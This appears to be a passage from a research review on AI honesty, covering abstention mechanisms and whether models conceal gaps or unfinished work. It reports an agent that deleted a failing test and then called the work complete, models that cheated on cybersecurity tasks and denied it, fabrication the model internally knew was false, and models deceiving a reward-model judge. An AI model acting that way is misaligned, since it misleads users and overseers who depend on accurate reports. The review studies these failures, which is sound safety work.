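Researchers have also not tested whether a model that learns to say "I don't know" becomes more open about unfinished work. Shi and colleagues found that abstention learned on unanswerable mathematics spread to factual questions, and Gao and colleagues found that it spread between subjects, but neither group looked at unfinished work. The general hypothesis predicts at least a slight increase in openness, while the local hypothesis gives no reason to expect one.

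### Whether the model represents that it doesn't know

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a mechanism for abstention in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier small model. The researchers broke the model's activity down into features, each roughly corresponding to a concept, and traced how these influence one another. One group of features, which represents being unable to answer, is active by default when a user asks a question. Features that respond to familiar names suppress this group.

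When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name switches off the "can't answer" features and the model replies with basketball. For the invented name Michael Batkin, those features stay on and the model declines to answer. When researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin plays chess.

The same mechanism can also fail without interference. When asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he hadn't written. According to the researchers, his name was familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, even though the model lacked the particular fact. On that explanation, the model failed to detect the gap in its knowledge, rather than detecting it and concealing it.

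This result fits the local hypothesis better. Training could remove abstention by weakening the default or by making familiar names suppress it more easily, and neither change would necessarily affect how a model reports on its work. But the evidence comes from a handful of prompts on one finished model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they didn't compare the mechanism before and after reinforcement learning.

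Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes cases of a different kind of failure, in which the model made something up while its internal activity represented the content as fabricated. The information was present and the output concealed it, as the general hypothesis would suggest. Anthropic selected these cases for discussion, so they show that such fabrication happens, but not how often it happens or what share of ordinary wrong answers to factual questions it explains.

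An agent's written reasoning sometimes shows that it had the relevant fact shortly before it wrote a misleading report. In one session that Zhang describes, an agent was asked to update a set of software tests. It noted in its reasoning that it had removed a test that kept failing, but its summary to the user marked the work as complete without mentioning the removal.

Questioning an agent afterwards gives less consistent results. Greenblatt and the company employee both found that models usually admit their mistakes. But *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. The institute counted an action as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule, and it didn't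 prompt any model to cheat. Models may be more willing to admit that they left work unfinished than that they broke a rule, though the studies also used different models and tasks.

Concealment is much easier to establish for agents than for factual answers. An agent that deleted a test can find the deletion in its record of the session, but when a model guesses a birthday, the only evidence of the guess is whatever its internal activity happens to preserve. A model that defends a wrong birthday may have mistaken familiarity for knowledge rather than concealed a guess.

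A model's written reasoning won't always show the difference. One researcher in the LessWrong discussion built a word game in which models had to link words through common phrases, with a reward model as the judge. The models learned to insist that their phrases were very common even when they weren't, which fooled the judge. They usually didn't mention this tactic in their reasoning.
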